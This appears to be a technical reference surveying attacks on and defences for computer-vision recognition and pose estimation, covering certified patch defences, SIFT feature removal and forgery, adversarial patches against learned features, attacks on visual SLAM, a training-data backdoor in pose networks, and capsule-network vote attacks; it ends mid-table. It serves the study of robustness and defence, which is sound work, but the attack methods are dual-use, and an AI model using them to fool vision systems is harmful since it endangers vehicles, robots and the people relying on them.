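A small example shows why the limit is one half. A robot has to find the only marker on a charging dock, and its camera supplies ten matches. Five put the marker two metres to the left, and five put it two metres to the right. One of these markers is real, and an attacker printed the other. The ten matches are the same whichever marker is real, so any rule that returns a single pose must be wrong in one of the two cases. If the attacker plants six matches against five genuine ones, maximum consensus picks the false marker.

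A sound method can still return both poses. Carlone adapts a technique called list-decodable regression, which produces a list of candidates of which at least one should be close to the truth. If a fraction α of the measurements is genuine, the list has N/α entries, where the user chooses N. The probability that it contains a good candidate is at least

1 − (1 − α/2)^(N/α)

With 1% genuine measurements and N = 10, the list has 1,000 entries and the probability is about 0.993.

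This guarantee also requires that the user know α and that the genuine measurements be varied enough that a wrong pose disagrees with most of them. In Carlone's tests, the second condition held only when at least half of the measurements were genuine, which is when a list is least needed. Carlone describes the guarantee as "of pure theoretical interest". A simplified version without the guarantee did well in practice, recovering all the rotations when several had generated different parts of the data.

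SIFT's voting table already produces a list of candidates. A conflict alarm would fire at the charging dock, alerting the robot to a problem, but it could not identify which marker to trust.

### Why insertion is harder still

Both kinds of guarantee assume that a true pose exists and that some genuine matches support it. In an insertion attack the object doesn't exist, so it has no genuine matches. If the attacker plants eight matches that agree on a pose and clutter adds two more, 80% of the matches are planted. Maximum consensus then returns the planted pose, and a method that returns a list of candidate poses returns only false ones.

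The guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires a majority of genuine matches and there are none. A better rule couldn't solve the problem with the same information, because a real sign on one street and a perfect picture of it on another can produce identical camera images, and therefore identical features. The empty junction behind the picture provides no matches that would count against it.

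A guarantee against insertion therefore needs a limit on what the attacker can change. For neural networks, researchers have mostly studied a limit on the size of an adversarial patch.

### Guarantees against small patches

A certified patch defence comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defines the certificate as a lower bound on the system's performance when an attacker can put any content in any allowed position. An adaptive attack cannot push performance below this bound unless it uses a larger patch or more patches than the proof allows.

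*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method for protecting images of 28 × 28 pixels against patches of up to 5 × 5. The method slides a grey square of 7 × 7 pixels over the image and classifies the result at each of 22 × 22 positions. Because the square is two pixels wider than the largest patch, it hides that patch completely in a block of 3 × 3 positions. The network's predictions in that block depend only on the untouched part of the image and should all give the true label.

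The program raises an alarm if two different labels each win all nine votes in some block. If an attacker makes a false label win a block, it conflicts with the true label and sets off the alarm. If no false label wins a block, the program returns the true label. The proof fails for images that the network misclassifies when the grey square hides something important. An ordinary image can also set off the alarm if the network makes the same mistake at nine neighbouring positions.

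Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, limited what each part of the network can see. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, each local feature depends on a region 483 pixels wide, which is larger than the whole input image. A small patch can therefore influence most of them. Xiang and colleagues used networks whose local features each depend on a much smaller region, such as 17 by 17 pixels. If the regions are r pixels wide and start every s pixels, a patch p pixels wide can reach at most

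⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

of them in each direction, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For example, a patch of 32 pixels, regions of 17 pixels and a spacing of 8 pixels give six, so the patch can reach at most a 6 × 6 block.

For each possible label, PatchGuard finds the block with the strongest evidence and ignores it. An attacker needs strong evidence inside the patch to cause a wrong label, but stronger evidence makes PatchGuard more likely to ignore it. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchGuard certified 26.0% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. Without an attack, it classified only 54.6% correctly, because small regions contain less information.

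Later defences used masks again. PatchCleanser, which Xiang published with two colleagues in 2022, classifies copies of the image, each with a different region masked. If the labels disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds a second mask, trying every position in turn. It accepts the minority label only if no second mask changes the label. If the network labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, a copy whose first mask hides the attacker's patch passes this test. A wrongly labelled copy fails, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label.

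*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. CertMask needs only one round of masks, arranged so that each possible patch is hidden by exactly six of them. If the masked images get different labels and one label has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one.

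The paper's theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but they don't prove that this vote recovers the right label. If the attacker lets one more masked copy receive the true label, that label has seven votes instead of six, and the program returns the most common label, which can be the attacker's. This may be hard to arrange in practice, but a certificate has to cover it. The 75.5% figure therefore has weaker support than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

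Masking defences have had difficulty with traffic signs. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of sign images for two networks, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on masked signs raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The tests used digital patches. They covered only 2,000 of the 12,630 available images because each image required 666 runs of the network.

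Raising an alarm is easier than recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) covers defences that guarantee a warning when a patch changes the label. On three image datasets, including one of traffic signs, its method's certified accuracy was 0.5 to 5.8 percentage points below its ordinary accuracy. The patches covered 2% to 2.4% of the image.

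Most of these percentages give the share of clean test images that would keep the right label if someone later added a patch. A car has only the image its camera took, which may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose label a patch has already changed. Those methods require every masked copy to have the same label as the whole image, but the copy that hides the patch has a different label. MRCert avoids this problem by testing up to four masks at once. It certified 35.1% of patched ImageNet images, but the patches were only 16 pixels wide.

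All of these proofs depend on the size limit. A square patch covering 2.4% of a square image is 15.5% as wide as the image. If a 75-centimetre sign fills the image, the patch corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres wide. The certificates therefore cover small stickers on real signs, but not a poster that imitates a whole sign.

### A spacing rule for pose votes

PatchGuard's formula leads to a similar rule for SIFT, which this reference derives as follows. Suppose that each feature depends on a square region r pixels wide. SIFT features can lie anywhere, so the regions are not restricted to a grid and s = 1. A patch p pixels wide can then reach a feature only if its region starts within a span of p + r − 1 neighbouring positions. Two features that are at least

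p + r − 1

pixels apart, horizontally or vertically, can't both be within reach of the same patch.

A pose agreement check could therefore count only matches that are at least this far from each other. An attacker who fills one patch with dozens of consistent features would then get one vote, and an attacker with t patches would get at most t votes.

If the program requires t + 3 such matches, at least three of them come from untouched parts of the image. As long as those three don't lie in a line, they determine the affine pose, and any planted matches must agree with it. For a single patch, the program would need four well-spaced matches.

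Untouched features can match by accident, and an attacker can plant a feature that agrees with them. Under the assumptions of the previous section, with a ratio test that removes 90% of false matches, about one image in ten contains an accidental pair that agrees on a pose. If the program required only three matches, a patch could supply the third in those images. Accidental trios appear in about one image in 28,000, so requiring a fourth match makes the attack much harder. These estimates ignore the spacing requirement, which would make accidents even rarer.

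The rule works only when the sign appears large in the image. With r = 16 pixels and the camera described earlier, a stop sign nine metres away is 100 pixels wide and a 12-centimetre sticker is 16 pixels wide, so features must be at least 31 pixels apart. At most nine can fit on the sign. At 25 metres, the sign is 36 pixels wide and features must be 21 pixels apart, so not even two fit. The rule also makes hiding attacks easier, because the attacker only has to spoil enough features to leave fewer than four well-spaced ones.

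If the patch is as large as the sign, it can cover any two features on the sign, however far apart they are. Further evidence has to come from outside the patch, such as from a stop line on the road, or from a source other than the camera.

### Counting independent channels

Researchers who combine sensors have reached similar limits. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) considers sensors that each report a range that should contain the true value. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle 38 to 44 metres away, a radar 40 to 43 metres, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, 60 to 62 metres. If at most one sensor is wrong, at least two of the ranges must contain the true distance, so it lies between 40 and 43 metres.

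If at most f of n sensors can be wrong, the system keeps only values that at least n − f sensors support. At least n − 2f of those sensors are honest, so when f is less than half of n, every remaining value lies within some honest sensor's range. The error therefore can't exceed the width of the widest honest range. Once half the sensors are compromised, they can support a false value on their own.

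Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014), in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, studied machines whose state changes according to known linear equations. They showed that a system can recover the true state despite f compromised sensors only if every pair of different states would produce different records at more than 2f sensors. As at the charging dock, if two states differ in only 2f records, an attacker can falsify f of those records when the machine is in one state and the other f when it is in the other, making the two states look identical.

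Only sensors that can tell the two possibilities apart count toward this condition. A lidar can detect a flat plate on a pole but may not be able to read the word STOP. A satellite receiver gives the car's position but doesn't observe the sign. A car with many sensors might therefore have only its camera and a stored map for deciding whether the plate is a stop sign.

The sensors must also be independent channels. Forty features on one poster form a single channel, because one print can falsify them all. Two cameras facing the same poster also form a single channel against a printed attack, but they are separate channels against someone who tampers with one camera's cable.

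In an insertion attack, an independent channel can provide evidence that the object is absent, which feature matching can't. A map that shows no stop sign at a junction contradicts a camera that detects one, whereas the empty junction behind a poster produces no votes. Recovering the truth when f channels are compromised requires at least 2f + 1 channels, but f + 1 are enough to detect a conflict, because at least one is uncompromised. With a camera and a map, a car could therefore detect that one of them was wrong, but it couldn't tell a forged sign from a real one installed too recently to be on the map.

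## Direct attacks on feature matching and geometric verification

In theory, an attacker who controls enough features can satisfy a pose agreement check. Since 2009, several groups have tested how hard it is to control features in working programs. Some attacks destroy true matches so that a program misses a known picture. Others add a competing group of matches or make a program accept false ones. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers edited image files. The exception used a printed disc with a repeating pattern, which worked against real cameras.

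### Hiding a picture from an image search

Much of the early work concerned search systems that look for pirated copies of photographs. Such a system stores SIFT features from a large collection and ranks the stored images by how many of their features match a suspect image. A pirate wants to alter a copy so that it still looks right but the system no longer finds the original. The pirate already has the original, because the copy came from it, but also needs to know that the system uses SIFT.

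In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed deleting an image's SIFT features. A small change in brightness can give a feature's pixel the same value as one of its neighbours in the difference image, and SIFT then no longer detects the feature. Their results suggested that this could defeat SIFT-based recognition.

In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010) repeated the attack on a search system that held 100,000 photographs. They attacked 1,000 of these at seven strengths. The strongest deleted 84% of the features on average, yet the system found the original every time.

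The attack failed because changing the brightness around one feature tends to create another nearby. In the average photograph, the strongest attack deleted 871 of the 1,034 original features and created 605 new ones. A new feature typically had the same scale as the old one and lay about three times that scale away, so the two descriptors summarised nearly the same pixels and were nearly the same.

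Pose votes would hardly change either. A feature with a scale of 1.6 pixels would move by about five pixels, while Lowe's 1999 limits allow an error of 20 pixels on an object 100 pixels wide. The attack also left 163 original features untouched, and SIFT may need only three to recognise an object. A road sign is much easier to hide because it has few features. If a stop sign yields eight or nine at 25 metres, an attacker would need to spoil only six or seven.

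The same four researchers reported a successful attack in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* (2010), this time by both removing features and forging new ones. One method removes a feature by lowering its contrast below the level that SIFT requires, and another forges a feature by raising a spot's contrast above that level. Both change the pixels as little as possible. In tests with 100,000 images, combinations of removal and forgery concealed pictures from a state-of-the-art search system.

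*Enlarging Hacker's Toolbox* (2012) presents a third method, which attacks the orientation of features. Turning a feature's orientation changes its descriptor, even though the feature stays in place. This should also disrupt pose voting, because any match that survives votes for an object turned by the same angle, with its centre in a different place. A turn of 60 degrees is enough to move the vote out of both orientation bins it would otherwise have entered.

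### Missing features as evidence of tampering

Forensic analysts use SIFT to find copy-move forgeries, in which someone copies part of a photograph and pastes it elsewhere in the same photograph. They match the photograph's features with one another instead of with a stored set. One detector from 2011 groups neighbouring features and reports a forgery if at least four matches link the same two groups. This rule resembles Lowe's minimum of three matches, but it doesn't require the matches to agree on a pose.

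Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2013) attacked this detector in *Removal and Injection of Keypoints for SIFT-Based Copy-Move Counter-Forensics*. A forger has to spoil only one feature in each matching pair. However, removing features can leave a textured area with hardly any, which is suspicious in itself. Amerini and colleagues therefore added new features whose descriptors did not match the old ones.

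They tried five ways of adding features to 1,338 images after removing the original ones. The injection rate, which counts only new features, averaged 27.9% for the best method and 11% for the weakest. In one example, a photograph had 73 features, removal left none, and injection added 35. The altered photograph had 12 matches with the original, but only one linked features in the same place.

Amerini and colleagues then tested two forgeries on the detector, which missed both. In the first, which copied a church window, removal eliminated every match, and injection put back three features without creating a new match. In the second, which copied a statue, removal cut the matches to two and injection raised them to three, one short of the threshold. Two examples don't establish a success rate, but the second illustrates a risk with any fixed threshold. A forger who can run the detector can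 keep making the image look more natural until one more match would trigger the detector.

*Forensic Analysis of SIFT Keypoint Removal and Injection* (2014) presents three detectors for textured regions where features are absent or oddly distributed. The researchers tested them first on images with features removed, and then on images where an attacker had also injected fake ones. The detectors exposed copy-move forgeries that had escaped SIFT-based detection. Adding features with the methods known at the time therefore did not hide all traces of removal.

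A camera system could use this idea to flag any high-contrast region with unusually few features. This would probably work better against edited video than against stickers, because a sticker usually has features of its own. Glare and dirt also remove features from genuine signs, so the camera system would need a higher threshold than the one a forensic laboratory uses.

### A competing picture

None of the hiding attacks above faced a geometric check. *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* (2012), by Do's group, describes an attack on a system that had one. A picture-in-picture places one image inside another, like a photograph of a room with a film playing on the television. This is already the hardest of the common distortions for search systems to handle. The group also designed each composite around how the target system worked, which combined SIFT features, a search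 for the nearest descriptors and a geometric step. Experiments with 100,000 real images confirmed that the composites could defeat recognition.

Such an image poses the same difficulty for geometric verification as the two markers at the charging dock, except that here both pictures can be real. If the system reports only the picture with the most support, an attacker can make it report the outer picture by choosing one with many features and giving the inner picture few.

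Lowe's recogniser is less exposed to this because it accepts every object with enough agreeing matches, even if another has more. To hide the inner picture from it, the attacker would also have to spoil most of that picture's features.

### Making unrelated images match

To cause a false acceptance, an attacker has to create agreement where there was none. The simplest way is to show the system a copy of the object, which the section on physical trials covers. Less obviously, an image can also pass without resembling the object at all.

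*A Survey on Kornia* (Riba, Shi and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on one pair of photographs. Kornia is an open-source image-processing library that lets a program calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the final result, even for hand-designed methods such as SIFT descriptors. Most attacks on neural networks rely on this calculation. Riba and colleagues knew of one earlier attack on local feature matching, a 2019 method that used noisy patches to stop images from matching, but of none that produced matches chosen by the attacker.

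They started with two photographs that didn't match and chose a homography to relate them. The program then adjusted both photographs to reduce a total penalty:

L = L_loc + α · L_desc + β · L_reg

- L_loc is the average squared distance between a feature in the first image and the place where the homography puts its partner from the second.
- L_desc is high when the partners' descriptors differ more from each other than from the most similar wrong descriptor.
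- L_reg is the average squared change in the pixels, which keeps both images close to the originals.

The weights α and β set the balance between the three terms. As the weighted sum fell, features appeared at the positions given by the homography, and their descriptors became more similar. At the end, a group of matches passed geometric verification with RANSAC.

This result weakens the first section's prediction that a confirmation alarm would reject a poster that didn't look like a stop sign. Apparently an image can have suitable features in the right places and still show something else.

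These results fall far short of showing that the attack could fool a car. Riba and colleagues gave no success rate. Their program had full access to the feature detector and descriptor, and it altered both images to make them match. Someone who prints a poster can't alter the photograph stored in the car, so changes to the poster alone would have to produce the match. The changes were also visible, or "not quite imperceptible" in the paper's words. They existed only as exact pixel values, which printing, distance and changing light would all disturb.

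The check in the demonstration was also easier to pass than Lowe's. RANSAC compared only the positions of features, and none of the three penalties involves scale or orientation. Lowe's voting stage requires a feature's scale and orientation to agree with the proposed pose. An attacker could add penalties for scale and orientation, but that would leave less freedom to satisfy the other three.

### Patches against learned features

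Many newer systems use features that a neural network has learned to find. One such network, SuperPoint, gives each feature a descriptor of 256 numbers. A system can still match these features by searching for the nearest descriptors and then run RANSAC.

Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, added two patches to each scene. They shaped the second patch to look, from a second viewpoint, the way the first patch looked from the first viewpoint. A matching program then tends to pair the first patch with the second instead of with itself. Since one patch is a transformed copy of the other, the false matches can agree on a transformation, as true matches do.

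Pao and colleagues ran the test on 59 scenes from HPatches, a standard collection of photographs taken from different viewpoints. They used a program to estimate the homography between each pair of views, then measured how often the estimate put a corner of the image within three pixels of its correct position. The table shows results for patches of size 128, the middle of the three sizes they tried.

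| Patches in the scene | Corners correct with SuperPoint | Corners correct with SIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 59% |
| Plain chessboard | 39% | 54% |
| Chessboard optimised against SuperPoint | 33% | 55% |

The paper reports that, with the optimised chessboard, features from the first patch were matched to the second patch at a rate of 0.83 and to their true position at a rate of 0.18. The effect on SIFT was much smaller, and optimising the pattern against SuperPoint did not increase it.

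A plain chessboard, which an attacker needs little knowledge to use, lowered SuperPoint's accuracy more than two patterns that Pao and colleagues had optimised without starting from a chessboard. Those two patterns left accuracy at 48% and 51%. A chessboard has a sharp corner wherever its squares meet, and SuperPoint's early training uses similar artificial patterns.

Patch size mattered more than optimisation. Doubling the chessboard's size cut the share of correct corners to 13%, while halving it left the share at 50%, almost the same as with no patch. The attacker also had to know how the camera would move, because the main test shaped the patches for each pair of views. When the patches stayed the same as the viewpoint changed, the plain chessboard reduced accuracy only to 42%.

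Pao and colleagues added all the patches digitally. They measured errors in a transformation between two views of a real scene, so their experiment concerns misplacement and doesn't establish that a patch can make a recogniser accept an absent object.

### Repeating patterns and camera pose

*Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that misleads programs that estimate the positions of several cameras from their photographs. The attack uses a disc of 12 identical slices as the background. The disc looks the same when turned by 30 degrees, so cameras on different sides of it see nearly the same background. The program can then place all the cameras on the same side.

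In the physical trials, Ding and colleagues placed 24 objects, one at a time, on printed discs with radii of 15 and 20 centimetres, and photographed each object with five cameras arranged around the disc. They compared an ordinary tabletop texture, a disc made from slices of that texture, and a disc whose slices they had optimised against a network called DUSt3R. The table gives the percentage of camera pairs for which each network estimated the relative rotation to within 15 degrees.

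| Network | Ordinary texture | Repeated slices | Optimised slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 100 | 32 | 0 |
| MASt3R | 99 | 45 | 6 |
| Ray Diffusion | 79 | 29 | 6 |
| Ray Regression | 79 | 27 | 10 |
| PoseDiffusion | 64 | 19 | 14 |
| RelPose++ | 57 | 30 | 20 |

The optimised disc required access to DUSt3R but also worked on the five other networks, which Ding and colleagues had not used to design it. The disc with repeated natural slices required no access to any network. Neither disc depended on a reference photograph or the exact camera positions.

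Ordinary repetition did much less harm. In simulated scenes, DUSt3R still got 89% to 97% of rotations right on woven fabric and tiled surfaces, but only 45% to 70% when Ding and colleagues cut the same textures into slices and arranged them around a centre. An attacker also needs a large pattern, because small patches are largely ineffective in this task, according to the supplement to *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack*. The discs filled a substantial part of each photograph.

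DUSt3R and MASt3R predict a three-dimensional position for every pixel instead of outputting camera poses directly. With DUSt3R, a separate step then aligns these predictions to estimate the poses. The supplement also includes a test on COLMAP, a widely used program that works more like Lowe's. COLMAP matches features between photographs and verifies their geometry before it accepts a camera pose. In this test, it used SuperPoint features and returned a pose for 58.5% of the images with the ordinary texture, 98.7% with the repeated slices and 97.3% with the optimised slices.

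Almost none of these poses were right. Even with the ordinary texture, only 1% of the relative rotations were correct to within 30 degrees, because five widely spaced photographs are too few for COLMAP to work well. The discs could hardly make its accuracy worse, but they made it accept many more wrong poses, which the supplement describes as "confident" but erroneous. A repeating pattern can increase the agreement between features without improving accuracy. The eight similar corners of a stop sign create a milder version of the same problem.

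### Attacks on visual mapping

A robot exploring a building may have to map it and find its own position on the map at the same time. This is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM). A visual SLAM program matches features from one video frame to the next and uses the matches to calculate how the camera moved. It can compare many frames, correct earlier errors and recognise places it has seen before, so it has more chances to detect a false match than a program that has only one photograph.

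In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which combines a neural feature detector with an established mapping program. They assumed the attacker could alter the video but knew nothing about the feature detector's internals. They used an unrelated image-classification network to find the changes, then applied them to recorded indoor video.

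The results varied widely between recordings. In one, where the camera moved around a room, the program tracked every frame before the attack but lost 75.7% of them at an attack strength of 0.05. In another, it lost 38.5% at a strength of 0.10, and the average position error rose from 16 to 63 centimetres. In a third, filmed close to a cluttered desk, it lost no frames even at the highest strength of 0.30, probably because the desk had enough distinctive features for the program to keep tracking.

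In the recording where the error reached 63 centimetres, Gkeka and colleagues got almost the same error, 61 centimetres, by altering only 39% of the frames instead of all of them. They altered frames when the program was already taking longer than usual to find a position.

Some of the results were erratic. When Gkeka and colleagues altered only the parts of the image that contained recognisable objects, one recording lost 91.9% of its frames at the weakest setting and none at the next two. The attack can make the program lose track of its position, but the attacker has little control over when that happens. None of these tests made the program report a position the attacker had chosen. The attack also requires access to the video between the camera and the program, which someone holding a poster in front of the robot doesn't have.

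### Corrupting the source of the votes

An attacker can also tamper with a neural network's training data to plant a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. *6DAttack* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor for networks that estimate the poses of objects. The network works normally until a particular three-dimensional object, the trigger, appears in view, and then it reports a wrong pose that the attacker has chosen. Guo and colleagues tested the method on three networks and three standard datasets, and report high success rates with no loss of accuracy when the trigger was absent.

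This gives the attacker much more control than the attacks on visual mapping, but it requires access to the training data. The attacker only has to place the trigger object in the scene, without forging any features there.

The result for PVNet, one of the three networks, is especially relevant to pose agreement. Each pixel that PVNet assigns to an object votes for where certain points on that object should be, and the program calculates the pose from the locations with the most votes. Thousands of votes can protect against a few bad pixels or a partly hidden object, but they protect much less against a backdoor, because a single network produces all of them and can shift them together. SIFT has no training data to corrupt in this way, but someone who could replace its stored photographs would have similar control over its votes.

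## Laboratory tests of neural networks that vote on parts and pose

Some designers have gone further than PVNet by making agreement between parts a step in recognition. They hoped an attacker would then have to forge an object's parts as well as its general look. Researchers have tested such networks mostly on small photographs, using attacks that change every pixel slightly. Only one of the experiments below used patches.

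### Votes from a learned matrix

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, while a capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers describing one part or object. A capsule network is a neural network built from capsules. *Learning with Capsules* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) explains the purpose of capsule networks with the "Picasso problem", in which a typical network often accepts a picture as a face when the eyes, nose and mouth are all present but in the wrong places.

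Capsule networks rely on the same regularity as SIFT. A moving camera changes the pixels in complicated ways, but each part keeps a simple relation to the whole object, which a matrix can express. If u is the list of numbers for part i, the network predicts the pose of object j as

û = W · u

where W is a matrix that the network has learned for that part and that object. The prediction û is the part's vote.

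SIFT calculates its votes from measured positions, scales and orientations, whereas a capsule network learns the transformation W that produces its votes from training images. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the learned transformation need not have an interpretable geometric form. Two votes can therefore have similar values without agreeing on where the object is.

The network combines the votes by a procedure called routing. In the most common version, each part starts by dividing its weight equally among all possible objects. The network then repeats three steps:

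1. For each object, it adds up the weighted votes to get a vector s.
2. It shrinks s to the length |s|² / (1 + |s|²), which is always below 1 and serves as its confidence that the object is present.
3. It multiplies each vote by the shrunken vector (a dot product), adds the result to that vote's running score, and divides each part's weight among the objects in proportion to the exponential of the score.

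Votes that point the same way as the total gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose a network has found two parts, the letters S and P, and is considering whether they belong to a stop sign or to a shop logo whose P is printed almost upside down. Each vote is an arrow showing which way the object's top points, with (1, 0) for upright. S votes (1, 0) for both objects. P votes (0.8, 0.6) for the stop sign, which is 37 degrees from S's vote, and (−0.8, 0.6) for the logo, which is 143 degrees from it. The table gives this reference's own calculation.

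| Round | Share of each letter's weight given to the stop sign | Confidence in stop sign | Confidence in logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.03 |

SIFT would reject both objects because its table needs at least three votes in one bin. A capsule network has no minimum number of votes, and it gives less weight to votes that are inconsistent with the others, whereas SIFT would discard them in its later fit.

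It also lets one part count for more than another. If an attacker makes the S's vote for the logo three times as long, without changing its direction, the same calculation gives a confidence of 0.89 in the logo and 0.44 in the stop sign. The P's vote for the logo still disagrees, but routing gives it little weight. SIFT's table counts every match equally, however strong.

### An attack aimed at the votes

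Two research groups reported in 2018 and 2019 that capsule networks withstood standard attacks better than comparable ordinary networks. Another group showed in 2019 that this didn't hold for every attack. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) asked whether the earlier attacks had simply been poorly suited to capsule networks.

They trained an ordinary network and a capsule network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide photographs in ten categories. Both used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, to process the image. In the capsule network, 1,024 part capsules then voted on the ten categories. On untouched images, the two networks were about equally accurate, at 92.2% and 92.8%.

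The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the network's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. PGD repeatedly calculates these gradients and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. When Gu and colleagues let it change each pixel by up to 3.1% of the full brightness range, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0% and the capsule network's to 17.3%.

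Their own attack takes the plain average of all the votes for each category, without routing, and changes the pixels to make that average wrong. The altered image then goes through the complete network, including routing. The attack cut the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83% and took slightly less computing time than the standard attack.

Gu and colleagues suspect that routing had obscured the gradients. Under their conjecture, the repeated reweighting makes it hard to calculate how a pixel affects the final answer, so PGD searched in poor directions and missed altered images that would have fooled the network. The results fit this well, since the attack became stronger when they removed routing from the calculation and changed nothing else about the network.

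They also recorded how the attacks changed the votes. Under the standard attack, most votes for the true category were nearly at right angles to the network's output for it, so they hardly counted. Votes for the strongest wrong category grew longer and gained weight, and the vote attack lengthened them further. Routing had amplified the false votes, as it did for the logo in the example above.

Training on attacked images, called adversarial training, restored much of the lost accuracy. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each network classified correctly. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

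| Data and training | Ordinary network | Capsule network, standard attack | Capsule network, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 43.9 | 45.5 | 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with vote attacks | – | 49.6 | 44.1 |
| SVHN, normal | 0.1 | 34.8 | 8.1 |
| SVHN, adversarial | 36.1 | 33.4 | 30.4 |
| SVHN, adversarial with vote attacks | – | 39.1 | 34.9 |

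After adversarial training, the capsule network did about as well as the ordinary one on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on SVHN, judged by the stronger attack on each, so learned voting had added almost nothing. The training also reduced the capsule network's accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images from 92.8% to about 76%.

Without adversarial training, the capsule network kept a small lead under the vote attack. Gu and colleagues decline to call it more robust, because it has more parameters and a better attack might remove the rest of the lead.

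*MSPCaps* (2025) reports that the larger version of a new capsule network stayed accurate on CIFAR-10 as attacks grew stronger, while a smaller version became less accurate than the original capsule design. The tests used two attacks developed for ordinary networks, a single-step attack and a ten-step attack called BIM. When Gu and colleagues used BIM against their own capsule network, it was 24% accurate if the attack targeted the network's output and 8% accurate if it targeted the votes. A good result under BIM alone is therefore weak evidence that the votes are hard to manipulate.

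### Redrawing the image as a check

A capsule's numbers should describe an object well enough to redraw it. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (Deng, Rahman and Wright, 2020) uses this idea to detect adversarial patches, adapting a method that others had proposed for detecting subtle pixel changes.

The capsule network first chooses a category. A second network, the decoder, receives only the 16 numbers in the capsule for that category and draws an image from them. If the drawing differs from the camera image by more than a threshold, the system flags the image. Deng and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would falsely flag 5% of untouched images.

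Deng and colleagues tested the alarm on handwritten digits (MNIST), SVHN and CIFAR-10, with patches added digitally. The patches covered 40% of each image because smaller ones failed to fool the networks. For comparison, they attached the same kind of decoder to an ordinary network.

Deng and colleagues did try adaptive attacks. A simple patch only had to cause a wrong label, while an adaptive patch also had to keep the redrawing error low. They tried 14 balances between these two aims and reported the one that most often caused a wrong label without setting off the alarm. The table's figures are all percentages of patched images.

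| Data | Simple patches detected, capsule network | Adaptive patches detected, capsule network | Adaptive patches that fooled the capsule network undetected | Adaptive patches that fooled the ordinary network undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6 | 87.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SVHN | 83.5 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 18.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |

The alarm worked well on digits against a plain background and poorly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best adaptive patch fooled the capsule network in 56.8% of images, and the alarm caught only about one in six of those. Adaptive patches also got past the capsule network more often than they got past the ordinary network on all three datasets.

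Deng and colleagues also built an improved capsule network in which each vote could include a learned shift. On CIFAR-10, adaptive patches fooled it without being detected in 29.4% of images, the lowest rate of the three networks. The researchers conclude that the alarm remains partly effective against patches even when the attacker knows about it. Every test supports this, but the remaining protection on photographs is small.

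The same kind of alarm did worse against subtle changes to the whole image. Gu and colleagues combined their vote attack with an attempt to keep the redrawing error low, and fooled a capsule network without being detected on 86.1% of small clothing pictures. In tests of this kind, the attack has turned some of the undetected images into recognisable pictures of the wrong category. The alarm is probably weak against insertion for the same reason, because if a poster shows a good stop sign, the winning capsule should describe it accurately and the decoder should redraw it well.

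### Finding the parts first

Other networks identify an object's parts before the object itself. *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes one called ROCK, based on a psychological theory that people recognise objects from their components.

ROCK first labels each pixel with a part, such as "bird head" or "bird torso", and keeps the largest connected area for each part. It then checks these areas against a list of expected links between parts, written by people. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and legs. Each expected link that ROCK finds adds to the category's score, and links that are common in the training images add more. ROCK picks the category with the highest score.

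These rules check which parts touch, but not their pose. A bird whose head is upside down, or joined to the wrong end of its torso, satisfies the rule that head and torso should be linked, as long as the pixel labels are right. The network that labels the pixels may have learned more about how parts are arranged, but the rules don't require it to.

The rules give a yes-or-no answer with no useful gradient, so Li, Wang and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to get around the rules. One ignored the rules and attacked the rest of the score, and the others tried to corrupt the part labels. The table shows accuracy under PGD for ROCK, for simpler versions of it, and for an ordinary network of similar design. The first dataset has 10 categories and the second has 125. The attacks could change brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255, by one level in the first dataset and half a level in the second.

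| Version | Pascal-Part-C (%) | PartImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one label per image | 5.4 | 23.1 |
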